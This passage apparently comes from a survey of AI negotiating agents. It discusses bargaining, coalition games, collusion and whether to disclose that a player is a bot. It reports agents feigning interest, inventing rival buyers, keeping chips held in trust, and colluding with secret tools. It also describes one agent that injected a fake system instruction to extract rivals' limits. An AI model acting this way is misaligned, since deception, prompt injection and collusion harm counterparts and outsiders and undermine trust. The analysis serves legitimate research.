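It also learned to start messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people in the training data rarely kept negotiating after a message that began this way, so the agent predicted that its offer would be accepted.

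A small older study, *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills*, found a similar pattern with a program that was not a language model. The program scored more points than its human partners, but the 11 pairs of a person and the program reached fewer agreements than 10 pairs of people did.

### Feigned interest

In one conversation that Lewis and colleagues published, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and the other items, four books and a ball, at nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball, and the person refused. The agent then said it needed the hats and offered the person the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 and the person 6. Because the agent had first asked for books it didn't value, it could later give them up as a concession.

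Lewis and colleagues write that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. People in the training data were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them would seldom write a deceptive message. An agent that chooses messages by their simulated scores will send one if it seems likely to raise its score. The researchers found "numerous cases" of feigned interest but did not report how often. Unlike Cicero, the agent kept no record of a plan, so the opening demand could have been a deliberate feint or just a greedy first offer.

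A smaller example shows how such a tactic affects the two scores. A and B must divide two books, one hat and three balls.

| Item | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each book | 2 | 1 |
| The hat | 3 | 5 |
| Each ball | 1 | 1 |

If both are honest, A can take the books and two balls while B takes the hat and one ball. Each scores 6. If A instead falsely insists that it will not accept any deal without the hat, it can later "concede" the hat in return for the last ball. A then scores 7 and B scores 5.

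The total is 12 in both cases, the most these items can yield, because A has the books, B has the hat and the balls are worth the same to each. The lie has moved a point from B to A without creating any value. (The Nash bargaining product would favour the honest split, at 36 to 35.)

The lie can also reduce the two parties' combined score. If B believes A and gives up the hat, A might get the hat and all the balls while B gets the books. A then scores 6, no more than it would have by being honest, and B scores only 2. If B walks away instead, both get nothing. A gains one point when the lie works and loses six when it ends the negotiation, so lying raises A's average score only if the extra risk of breakdown is below one in seven.

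### Separating the offer from its wording

Lewis and colleagues used one network to choose both the terms and the words. Rewarding high scores therefore changed the agent's English as well as its offers, and could reinforce a phrase like "I agree" because of its effect on the practice partner. The designers also had no separate record of the agent's intended offer, so they could not check it before the agent wrote the message.

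*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, by He, Chen and colleagues, introduced the CraigslistBargain data set and a way to split a bargaining program into two parts. One part chooses a move, such as offering $50 for a bicycle, and the other puts it into words. Designers can then train the first part to make better offers without affecting the second part's English.

Separating planning from writing messages can also make some lies easier to detect. If A's plan records that A would accept a deal without the hat, a program can check A's messages against the plan and block any that say otherwise. As with Cicero, this works only if the designers require messages to match the real plan.

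Later work with general-purpose language models can skip this training because the models already write fluent English and users can describe a strategy in a prompt. NegotiationArena, by Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), was an early platform for testing them. Its main result, as summarised in *LLM Rationalis?* by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), was that agents could raise their payoffs by up to 20% through behavioural cues, and that they also showed irrational tendencies.

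### An international competition between prompts

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and then had the agents bargain with one another. The competition drew 278 people from more than 40 countries, and the agents completed 180,098 negotiations. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents each met every other agent twice, once in each role, in three exercises:

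- the price of a used chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss
- an employment contract with several terms
- a rental contract with several terms.

In the two contracts, the sides cared about different terms, so both could gain by trading concessions. An agent that did not reach an agreement received 500 of a possible 3,500 points.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with an instruction to forget anything it had learned about negotiation and follow the participant's advice. Depending on the prompt, agents reached a deal over the chair in 40% to 86% of their negotiations. This fits the point in *Agentic markets* that the bargaining performance of language-model agents depends strongly on how people prompt them.

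A newer model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt's warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests) from 0 to 100. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

The table uses the published regression results to compare agents whose prompts differed by 50 points on one scale and were equal on the other. "No clear effect" means the result was not statistically significant.

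| Outcome in the final round | 50 points more warmth | 50 points more dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | Higher in all three exercises | No clear effect |
| Gain on the chair, all negotiations | About $3 more | About $3 more |
| Gain on the chair, when there was a deal | No clear effect | About $4 more |
| Employment points, all negotiations | 112 more | No clear effect |
| Employment points, when there was a deal | 33 fewer | 28 more |
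| Rental points, all negotiations | 226 more | No clear effect |
| Rental points, when there was a deal | 90 fewer | No clear effect |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher in all three exercises | No clear effect |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, and agents got nothing without a deal. In the contracts, warm agents settled for slightly worse terms when they reached a deal. The two sides' combined points were also higher with a warm agent, but this difference disappeared among completed deals, so there is no sign that warmth helped agents find better trades.

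In Vaccaro and colleagues' regressions, dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal in any exercise, including the preliminary one. The regressions therefore do not support their claim that dominant agents caused more negotiations to break down. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

These effects are also small. Warmth and dominance together account for about 1% or less of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Participants' prompts became less warm and more dominant between the two rounds, so they seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from their early results.

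The satisfaction scores need particular care because AI agents produced them. To check such scores, the researchers had a model read transcripts of people's negotiations and guess how each person had rated the experience. The guesses had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's own ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. The AI agents' ratings barely varied among negotiations that ended in a deal, so the score mostly reflected whether the two sides had agreed and is a poor measure of how an agent treated its partner during the negotiation.

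### What the successful agents did

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes several of the prompts. "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, and it gained little. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each negotiation by working out its goals, how important each issue was, and when to walk away.

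The "Therapist 2.0" agent had instructions to build rapport above all, behave like a therapist, and use everything it learned by listening "to get every drop of value you can". It scored well on its own gains, the two sides' joint gains and its counterpart's satisfaction. Whether it was manipulative depends on how it used what it learned. It could have used a partner's stated needs to find a trade that suited both, or it could have encouraged the partner to confide by seeming to be on their side and then used the answers against them. The competition's scores do not distinguish between the two.

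"Inject+Voss", a clearer case, sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction, asking for three offers from its opening position to its best and final one. It added that the answers "will not be visible to me". This lie persuaded other agents to reveal their limits. When a counterpart later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" It was among the best at claiming value for itself, but Vaccaro and colleagues place it in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. This lowered its overall rank because the competition scored satisfaction as well as profit.

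### Comparing models' concessions with people's

In December 2025, Shah and colleagues compared four language models with people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier experiment. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer privately valued the house at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000, so any price in between was better for both than no deal.

The researchers tracked how each side's offers changed by fitting a curve,

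y = d + b·tanh(ax − c),

where y is the offer on turn x. The curve is flat, then steep, then flat again, like someone who holds firm, concedes quickly and holds firm once more. Its middle is at price d, and b is half the distance between the two flat parts. The steep part lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. In a negotiation of T turns, the rigidity index is

1 − 1.32/(|a|T).

The index is 0.75 if the steep part of a seller's concessions takes 1.5 turns of a six-turn negotiation, and zero if it takes all six. The table gives median results for negotiations in ordinary language. Each model played both buyer and seller, in 100 negotiations.

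| Negotiators | Price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People typically settled halfway, which gave each side $5,000 of the $10,000 at stake. With two of the models, the buyer typically got the full $10,000. Sellers played by GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions not to.

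The rigidity index is a poor guide to who bargained well, and the prices are better evidence. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers conceded steadily and still got the best possible price, because its sellers gave way. The fitted curves are also poorly constrained, because each has four adjustable parameters and most negotiations lasted only five or six turns.

Shah and colleagues then changed the two sides' deadlines and their alternatives to a deal. A seller with another buyer waiting should get a better price than one who has to sell today. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios when it also had details of the house and its neighbourhood. GPT-4.1-nano's median never fell below $233,800, even when the buyer had the stronger position.

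The researchers also looked for invented alternatives, such as another buyer who didn't exist. People invented them 3% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and o4-mini 7%. With 100 negotiations per model, differences this small could be due to chance. The models invented alternatives more often when they lacked details about the house.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, which is too few to establish that, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The models also bargained only with copies of themselves. A model that gives everything away when selling to its own copy might respond differently to a person's offers.

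Bargaining benchmarks are starting to include human participants. In *PieArena* (2026), language models negotiate with copies of themselves, other models and people, using scenarios adapted from business-school courses.

### Agreements that have to be carried out

A deal may also turn out to be worth less than it seemed. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tests this with six simulated countries that negotiate in pairs over tariffs and shares of each other's imports. In each five-year game, the countries negotiate once a year, and the simulation then calculates what they actually deliver each quarter.

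The program rejects a deal if its terms are impossible or too vague to turn into a tariff or a trade share. A valid deal can still go partly unfulfilled. Suppose an exporter can produce 100 units but has agreed to supply 80 to one country and 60 to another. If the two countries have equal priority, they receive about 57 and 43 units, so the exporter has broken both commitments, perhaps without ever having lied.

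A country's final score combines economic growth, inflation, unemployment, its trade balance and how far it met its trade targets. Kong and colleagues compared five kinds of agent, each kind running three of the six countries in a game.

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
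| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

TACTIC, the researchers' own agent, first chooses a product, a main demand, a limit on what it will concede and a fallback, then writes messages to fit that plan. A separate check rejects unworkable terms before TACTIC signs a deal. After each game, TACTIC records which deals turned out as promised and how reliable each partner was.

Kong and colleagues say the agreement rate is a poor proxy for a deal's value. Their table only weakly supports this, because the five agents rank in the same order by agreement rate and by score. But the agreement rate doesn't show how much the scores differ. TACTIC had only 5 percentage points more of its proposals accepted than the agent with memory, but scored 8.6 points higher.

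A second experiment gives better evidence that results after signing matter. Over 20 games in a row, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that forgot everything between games started at about the same level but reached only 65.2. All the language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers designed both the test and the winning agent. TACTIC's lead might therefore be smaller with other models or on other tests.

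### Four things to measure

These studies mix up four qualities of a negotiator: how much it earns, how much the two sides gain together, whether it is honest, and whether the other side would deal with it again. An agent can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | Own profit | Joint gain | Honesty | Willingness to deal again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal (Lewis and colleagues) | Points | Share of deals that no other split could improve for one side without hurting the other | Examples, but no rate | Not measured |
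| Negotiation competition (Vaccaro and colleagues) | Points or dollars | Combined points, in the contracts | Not measured | Only satisfaction, as rated by AI |
| House sale (Shah and colleagues) | Price | Fixed at $10,000 for any deal | Invented alternatives only | Not measured |
| TradeWar (Kong and colleagues) | Economic score | No combined score | Not measured | Not measured, though countries meet repeatedly |

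Later work on the Deal or No Deal conversations added other measures but had the same gaps. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) scored agents on how humanlike their messages were, what they earned, how often they reached a deal and how varied their language was.

A model's own profit can also be uninformative when the model bargains only with itself. In the house sale, the buyer's and seller's gains add up to $10,000 at any price they agree on, so every model averages $5,000 per deal across the two roles, whether it splits the gains evenly or gives them all to the buyer.

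Measures of joint gain do not detect when an agent pretends to want an item. In the example with the books, hat and balls, the honest and dishonest deals both total 12 points, and in neither could one side do better without the other doing worse. A scores 7 by lying and 6 by being honest, so a measure of A's own score would rate the lie as better. To detect the lie, researchers have to compare what A said about the hat with what A would really have accepted. This is easier than in most human negotiations because the researchers assign the values themselves.

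A test of whether agents keep their agreements, like the contract experiments by Sajja and colleagues, would also miss the lie, because A hands over the hat as agreed.

Whether the lie is worth telling depends partly on whether B would deal with A again. Suppose A and B will have another set of items to divide, and an honest deal would again give A 6 points. The lie gains A one point now, but A loses those 6 points if B finds out and refuses the second deal. On average, A comes out ahead only if the chance of that is below one in six. In a test made up of single negotiations between strangers, that chance is zero because there is no second deal to refuse.

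## Coalitions among three or more players

When two people bargain, either can stop a deal by refusing it, but among three people, two may agree without the third. Suppose any two of Ann, Ben and Carl can decide how to divide $300. Ann and Ben agree to take $150 each. Carl, who would get nothing, offers Ben $200 and keeps $100. Ann, now left out, offers Carl $150, and so on. No agreement is stable, because whatever the division, some pair could do better by changing it at the third person's expense.

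A coalition is a group of two or more players who coordinate against the others or without them. In games with three or more players, each player has to choose an ally as well as terms, and may accept poor terms for fear of being left out.

### The alliance dilemma

Two players who would both gain by joining forces may still not do it, because each wants the other to make the sacrifice. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. One arises in the chip game described earlier, in which the players with the most chips share a prize of 1. Suppose Carl throws all his chips away, while Ann and Ben each choose whether to give all their chips to the other or throw them away.

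| | Ben gives | Ben throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives | Ann ½, Ben ½, Carl 0 | Ann 0, Ben 1, Carl 0 |
| Ann throws away | Ann 1, Ben 0, Carl 0 | ⅓ each |

If Ann and Ben both give, each gets half the prize and Carl gets nothing. But Ann does better by throwing her chips away, whatever Ben does. She gets the whole prize instead of half if he gives, and a third instead of nothing if he doesn't. The same is true for Ben, so they face a prisoner's dilemma inside a game where the three players' winnings always add up to the whole prize.

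In the full game, players hand over one chip per turn, so Ann can stop as soon as Ben does. This protects her only partly, because nobody has a reason to give away the last chip when no turn remains for the other player to return the favour. A player who foresees this also has less reason to give the chip before it.

An alliance can also fail when neither ally is tempted to cheat. In a game called Matching, three players each choose left or right. A player who differs from the other two gets nothing, and those two share the prize equally. If all three match, each gets ⅓. Suppose Carl always chooses left. Ann and Ben would get ½ each if they both chose right, and neither could gain by switching back to left. But if only one of them chooses right, that player gets nothing. In Hughes and colleagues' simulations, the two learning agents in Ann and Ben's position both ended up choosing left and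 got ⅓ each.

The researchers also randomly generated 1,000 three-player games with two actions per player. In 54% of them, some fixed policy for one player created an alliance dilemma for the other two.

A learning agent did form an alliance when Hughes and colleagues replaced another player in the chip game with a program that copied whatever the agent did. The agent learned to give the program chips, and the two shared the prize.

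### How Cicero allowed for conversations it could not hear

A Diplomacy player has to reckon with alliances among rivals whose messages it never sees. If Cicero is playing England, it knows what France and Germany have each told it, but not what they have told each other. Bakhtin and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. Cicero predicts each player's orders from the board, the recent orders and its own conversation with that player. If it has planned an attack on Germany with France, its prediction for Germany leaves the plan out, because Germany should not know about it.
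2. It samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders, treating these predictions as independent.
3. It gives more weight to combinations that players tend to choose together.
4. It looks for the orders that do best against the weighted combinations, while staying reasonably consistent with what it has said.

The weight of a combination a is proportional to

p_joint(a) / p_separate(a).

Here p_joint comes from a model in which one player's orders can depend on another's, and p_separate comes from a version that treats players as independent. The joint model was first trained on human games, where players' orders often fit together because they had talked, so it captures some effects of conversation without simulating the conversation itself.

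Suppose England has an army in Burgundy. From its separate conversations, Cicero estimates a 60% chance that France will attack the army and a 30% chance that Germany will support that attack. Suppose also that the joint model rates orders that fit together as 1.6 times as likely as they would be by chance, and orders that don't as 0.4 times as likely.

| France | Germany | Separate predictions | Weight | After reweighting |
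|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Supports the attack | 18% | 1.6 | 30% |
| Attacks | Does something else | 42% | 0.4 | 18% |
| Does something else | Supports the attack | 12% | 0.4 | 5% |
| Does something else | Does something else | 28% | 1.6 | 47% |

The chance of a supported attack, which could drive the army out, rises from 18% to 30%. Cicero now has more reason to defend Burgundy, although neither country has mentioned a plan.

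The weights reflect how players usually coordinate in such a position, rather than any agreement between France and Germany. If the two have been loyal to each other for years, Cicero can account for that loyalty only to the extent that their recent orders show it. The first step also assumes that Germany has not seen Cicero's messages to France, which is false if France passes them on.

### Six parties and one deal

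Language models have to manage such alliances entirely through talk. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise from negotiation courses. A company that wants to build something, such as an airport, negotiates with a funder, environmentalists and three other parties over five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 turns the company makes a final proposal, which succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the funder.

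The rules allow five parties to make a deal that gives the sixth less than its minimum. Of the 55 deals that could succeed, only 12 meet all six minimums. GPT-4 reached a successful deal in 81% of games but met all six minimums in only 33%, so in nearly half of all games one party did worse than it would have with no deal.

The researchers then told some agents to be greedy, or to sabotage the talks by isolating one party. A saboteur either had an assigned target or chose its own. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests with other models.

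| Behaviour | Deals, GPT-4 (original study) | Deals, GPT-4o mini (repeat) | Deals, Qwen2.5-72B (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties compromise | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| The environmentalists are greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| The company is greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Saboteur chooses its own target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur has an assigned target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

A greedy company lowered GPT-4's deal rate the most, which makes sense because the company can veto a deal and speaks last. The other rows are less consistent, and with 20 games per test, differences of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance.

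A saboteur can also hurt one party without lowering the deal rate. Qwen2.5-72B reached a deal in 85% of games with or without a saboteur, but a party scored less when the saboteur was told to isolate it. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that these attacks worked best when the saboteur wanted much the same things as the company and the funder, because the three then formed a powerful coalition.

A party can lose out even when nobody is sabotaging the negotiation. When all parties compromised, none of Qwen2.5-72B's deals met all six parties' minimum scores. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tracked the worst-off party's score to check whether models were combining against one player. They take it as reassuring that this score mostly rose and fell with the total, but it could do so and still stay below that party's minimum.

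A simple program in which each party adjusted the last proposal until it met its own minimum reached a deal in 63% of games and satisfied all six parties in 47%, more often than GPT-4 had. Two models based on DeepSeek-R1 satisfied everyone in 55% and 65% of games. These models are from early 2025, so current ones may find such deals more reliably.

### One person among three AI players

In the building negotiations, the researchers assigned the roles and everyone worked towards one deal. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets players form and break their own alliances in a war game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to conquer two regions. A player can start one private conversation per turn and can send troops to help a rival. Agreements are not binding, and only one player can win.

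One of their experiments comes close to measuring how much exclusion hurts a player. They barred one AI player from all negotiations while the other three negotiated as usual. Its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3% (p = 0.013). A player told to deal with only one opponent won 16.7% of its games, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). However, it kept 77.0% of its agreements instead of 70.6%.

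Telling a player to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%. Telling it instead to bargain harder, or to ask for more troops, raised the rate nearly as much, to 30.9%.

The researchers also ran 82 games with one person and three AI players. People won 41.5% of these games, compared with 22.0% for a mix of models playing from the same positions. People were much less willing than the models to help rivals. They promised troops in about 6 of every 100 deals, while the models made about 38 such promises per 100 deals.

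In *Cooperate to Compete*, people kept 65.4% of their agreements and a mix of AI models kept 70.2%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.43). Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, clearly more than people did, and it is the only model for which the evidence supports the paper's description of people as significantly less reliable than AI partners. But Gemini also sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, judging by its private reasoning, compared with 20.2% for the mix.

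In So Long Sucker, a four-player game by John Nash and three other game theorists, three AI players did worse than the person they faced and did not team up effectively against that person. Players capture one another's chips, and the last survivor wins. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) describes it as a game of temporary alliances and inevitable betrayal. The website *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that people won 88.4% of 605 completed games against three AI players in early 2026. None of the models was among the strongest at the time, and people finished only about one in six of the games in which they had taken a turn.

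The site attributes the human players' success to fighting among the AI players, because 86% of the AI players' captures were of other AIs. Random targeting would give 67%, since two of each AI player's three rivals were AIs. The figure counts against the idea that the AIs ganged up on the person, but it does not show that they preferred to attack each other, because the person may have been harder to catch.

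### Do copies of one model side with each other?

In So Long Sucker, three copies of Kimi K2 did no better against people than a team of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, though copies of a model could make a more dangerous coalition because they reason alike. People won 92.8% of 207 games against the copies and 87.6% of 226 games against the mixed team.

Against other models, Gemini 3 Flash offered to hold their chips in an "alliance bank", then kept them. In 16 games among four copies of itself, it never mentioned the bank and proposed taking turns instead. The site concludes that Gemini exploits weak opponents and cooperates with those it expects to reciprocate. But the copies may have agreed only because they all tended to propose the same thing. And because no other model played in those games, they could not show whether Gemini favours its copies over others.

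In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether a model cooperates differently when told that its opponent is the same model. Two models each received 10 points per round for 20 rounds and chose how many to put in a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so for each point a player put in, that player lost 0.2 points and the other gained 0.8. In some prompts, the researchers called the opponent "another AI agent", and in others they falsely said it was the same model.

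When both players were instructed to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if it was told it was playing against itself. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more. With reworded instructions and no reminders of the rules, the differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more. Telling the models they were playing against themselves changed their behaviour, but not in a consistent direction.

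Other experiments have found a bias towards AI sources. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models accepted a group's answer more readily when the group was labelled as their own, and the increase was largest for fellow AIs. But they did not discount answers that people agreed on, and agreeing with an answer is different from joining an alliance. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces a related effect in team games to identity labels in the prompt, which influenced the models even when the labels were wrong. Hiding the labels may be a simple precaution.

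None of this rules out favouritism towards copies. Researchers could test for it directly by giving a model equally good offers from a copy and from a person, swapping the labels, and checking whether its choice of ally changes.

### Collusion and harm to outsiders

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a definition under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense, even if they do so openly or unintentionally. Every successful attack by two Diplomacy allies would then count as collusion. But Diplomacy players have accepted that rivals may plot against them in private, while poker players have agreed to rules that forbid it. Whether an alliance is fair therefore depends partly on what the outsider agreed to.

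Even in Diplomacy, an alliance that two friends arrange before the game is unfair to the other five players. Paying players by the hour, as the Diplodocus tournament did, gives friends less reason to do this. Hiding usernames, as Cicero's league did, makes it harder to recognise a friend or return a favour from an earlier game. Neither measure stops friends from messaging each other outside the game.

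Copies of an AI agent may coordinate even when researchers cut off all communication between them, as copies of DORA did in no-press Diplomacy. The Diplodocus tournament avoided this by putting only one AI agent in each game. Auditors can also look for collusion afterwards. *Colosseum* (2026) does so by measuring how much better the group would have done at its stated goal if some of the agents had acted differently.

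Agents may also collude when somebody offers them the means. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered models a secret advantage to share with one partner in four-player games, and told them it was unfair to the others. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two always refused this offer, but often accepted when it didn't mention that the advantage was unfair. In games with four of the smaller models, those with the secret advantage outscored the others.

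A player can look like a good ally to one partner while working against another. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' games, the agent playing Yellow had alliances with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. An evaluator who counted successful joint moves, or asked Blue to rate Yellow at that point, would have judged Yellow cooperative.

An assessment of an agent's conduct therefore has to include the outsider's result and whether the allies could have spared them. In the chip game, any gain for Ann and Ben comes out of Carl's share, so they could not have spared him. The parties to the building negotiations had a choice, because 12 of the 55 possible deals met everyone's minimum. An agent that settles for one of the other 43 has cooperated with four parties at the expense of a fifth.

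## Reputation, and what people do when they know the partner is a machine

A player's reputation is what others expect of it because of its past conduct. A party left out of one deal can refuse to help the others with the next, but only if it meets them again and recognises them. Many of the agents described so far, including Cicero, played people who could not have recognised them in a later game.

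### When cheating costs more than it gains

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get R each, and two who both defect get P each. If only one defects, that player gets T and the other gets S, where T > R > P > S. Suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability δ, and that a player's partner retaliates permanently, cooperating until the player's first defection and defecting ever after. If the player always cooperates, the expected total is

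R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If the player defects at once, the best total is T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the values T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, which put the threshold at 7/20, or 0.35. Its players met again with probability 0.8, so cooperating was worth 150 points and defecting 105. If the probability had been 0.2, defecting would have been worth more, at 41.25 points to 37.5. Cooperation isn't guaranteed even above the threshold, because constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium. Each player therefore needs a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

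Reputation can have the same effect when partners change. Suppose a player meets someone new every round, and there is a probability r that all later partners hear of a breach and defect against that player from then on. With the same numbers, a breach gains 7 points now and risks 13 points in every later round, an expected loss of 52r. Breaching is no longer worthwhile once r is above about 13%. In an anonymous one-off game, r and δ are both zero, so a breach leads to no later loss.

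Diplomacy players in an anonymous league are between these cases, because they meet every turn but can't carry a reputation into the next game. Games in the Diplodocus tournament ended at random, so players still had some future to protect. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing at the start of every year from 1909 to 1912, and 60% from 1913. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Diplomacy players use what they know of one another's styles to decide whom to trust. They hid names anyway, partly because players might otherwise have ganged up on the agent just to settle whom to attack first.

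### Hiding the machine

Diplodocus's opponents knew that each game included a program, and several said they had tried to identify it so they could attack it, though they often failed. Meta's researchers did not tell Cicero's opponents that a program was playing. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. They also expected that players who knew about it would look for it and then favour or shun it, which would make its results hard to interpret.

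They also describe safeguards besides the website's general notice about AI. After the experiment, the researchers informed all participants, asked players for consent to publish their conversations with Cicero, and gave them ways to contact the team. But the website's notice said that certain game modes let users play against AI agents, which could have led people to assume that other games had only human players.

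Later researchers have been more open with players. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, players knew in advance that they would face bots and tried to identify them. Even in their first game, they averaged 0.77 on the F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that people can recognise Cicero, because in a game with three people and four copies of Cicero, a player who called every opponent a bot would score 0.8 on the usual version of the measure.

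The main objection to concealment is that people who don't know they are dealing with a machine cannot choose how to treat it, or whether to deal with it at all. Telling them afterwards does not give them that choice. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, argue that the people who interact with machines must decide whether to allow concealment, as a matter of autonomy and dignity. A machine cannot ask permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy beforehand. The researchers compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, but consider hidden bots more ethically difficult.

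Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher in data ethics, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped for a default "right to know", at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Diplomacy players spend hours building relationships, so a game may be less harmless by that standard than it seems. Cicero's researchers mention requiring bots to be disclosed in commercial and political settings as one protection against manipulation. Their reasons for hiding Cicero apply to a controlled test and do not support hiding an agent in ordinary use.

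### What disclosure does to cooperation

Meta's worry that people would treat a known machine differently had some experimental support. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, first showed how well a program could cooperate when people did not know what it was. Their program, S#, plays repeated two-player games using a set of ready-made strategies. It keeps an "aspiration level", the average payoff it expects to achieve per round, and works as follows:

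1. It finds the strategies that could reach the aspiration level.
2. Among these, it chooses one that fits its partner's latest proposal, if there is one.
3. It follows that strategy for several rounds and sends messages that match it, such as offers and threats.
4. It adjusts the aspiration level to what it earned, then chooses again.

In the final experiment, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with one another and with S#. In some games, players could send messages from a list of 19. These non-binding messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many people could not tell S# from a human player.

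Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than pairs of people did. S# usually did what it had proposed and kept cooperating once both sides had started, whereas many people broke off cooperation or failed to keep their word. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had done neither.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then tested what happened when people thought they were playing with a machine. They recruited 698 people to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, either with another person or with S++, a version of the program that sends no messages. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest, 340 people in all, the opposite.

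People cooperated with the program, S++, in 46% of rounds and with other people in 41%. But believing that a partner was a bot, whether or not it was true, lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. The difference was not significant in the first round, but it was by the second and lasted through all 50. S++ therefore did better than a human partner when people thought it was human, but worse when they knew it was a bot. The researchers told another 190 people that they would probably do better by treating the bot like a person, but this had no effect.

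S++'s aspiration level fell when people defected, and it fell further when they knew they were playing with a bot. A lower level makes S++ less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, so people's distrust of a machine can make it less cooperative.

Disclosure does not always have this effect. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, labelling the bots made no significant difference to the players' wealth or satisfaction. That test had only 128 people in 32 networks, so it could have missed a modest effect.

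### Talking to a machine that people know is a machine

Anwar and Georgalos tested a modern language model, GPT-5.2, with 180 people who knew they were playing with an AI. Another 54 people played with each other. Everyone played seven repeated games with the payoffs given above.

| Partner and communication | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
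| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | About 77% | 69% |

A single chat produced almost all of the gain. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further chats added little because GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and seldom defected first. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases without chat, 81.5% with one chat and 95.0% with a chat before every round.

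The first column better measures how people treated the AI, because the second also depends on what the partner did. The AI's eight-point lead over human partners in the first column is borderline significant, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games. Still, there is no sign that people cooperated less with a machine they could talk to.

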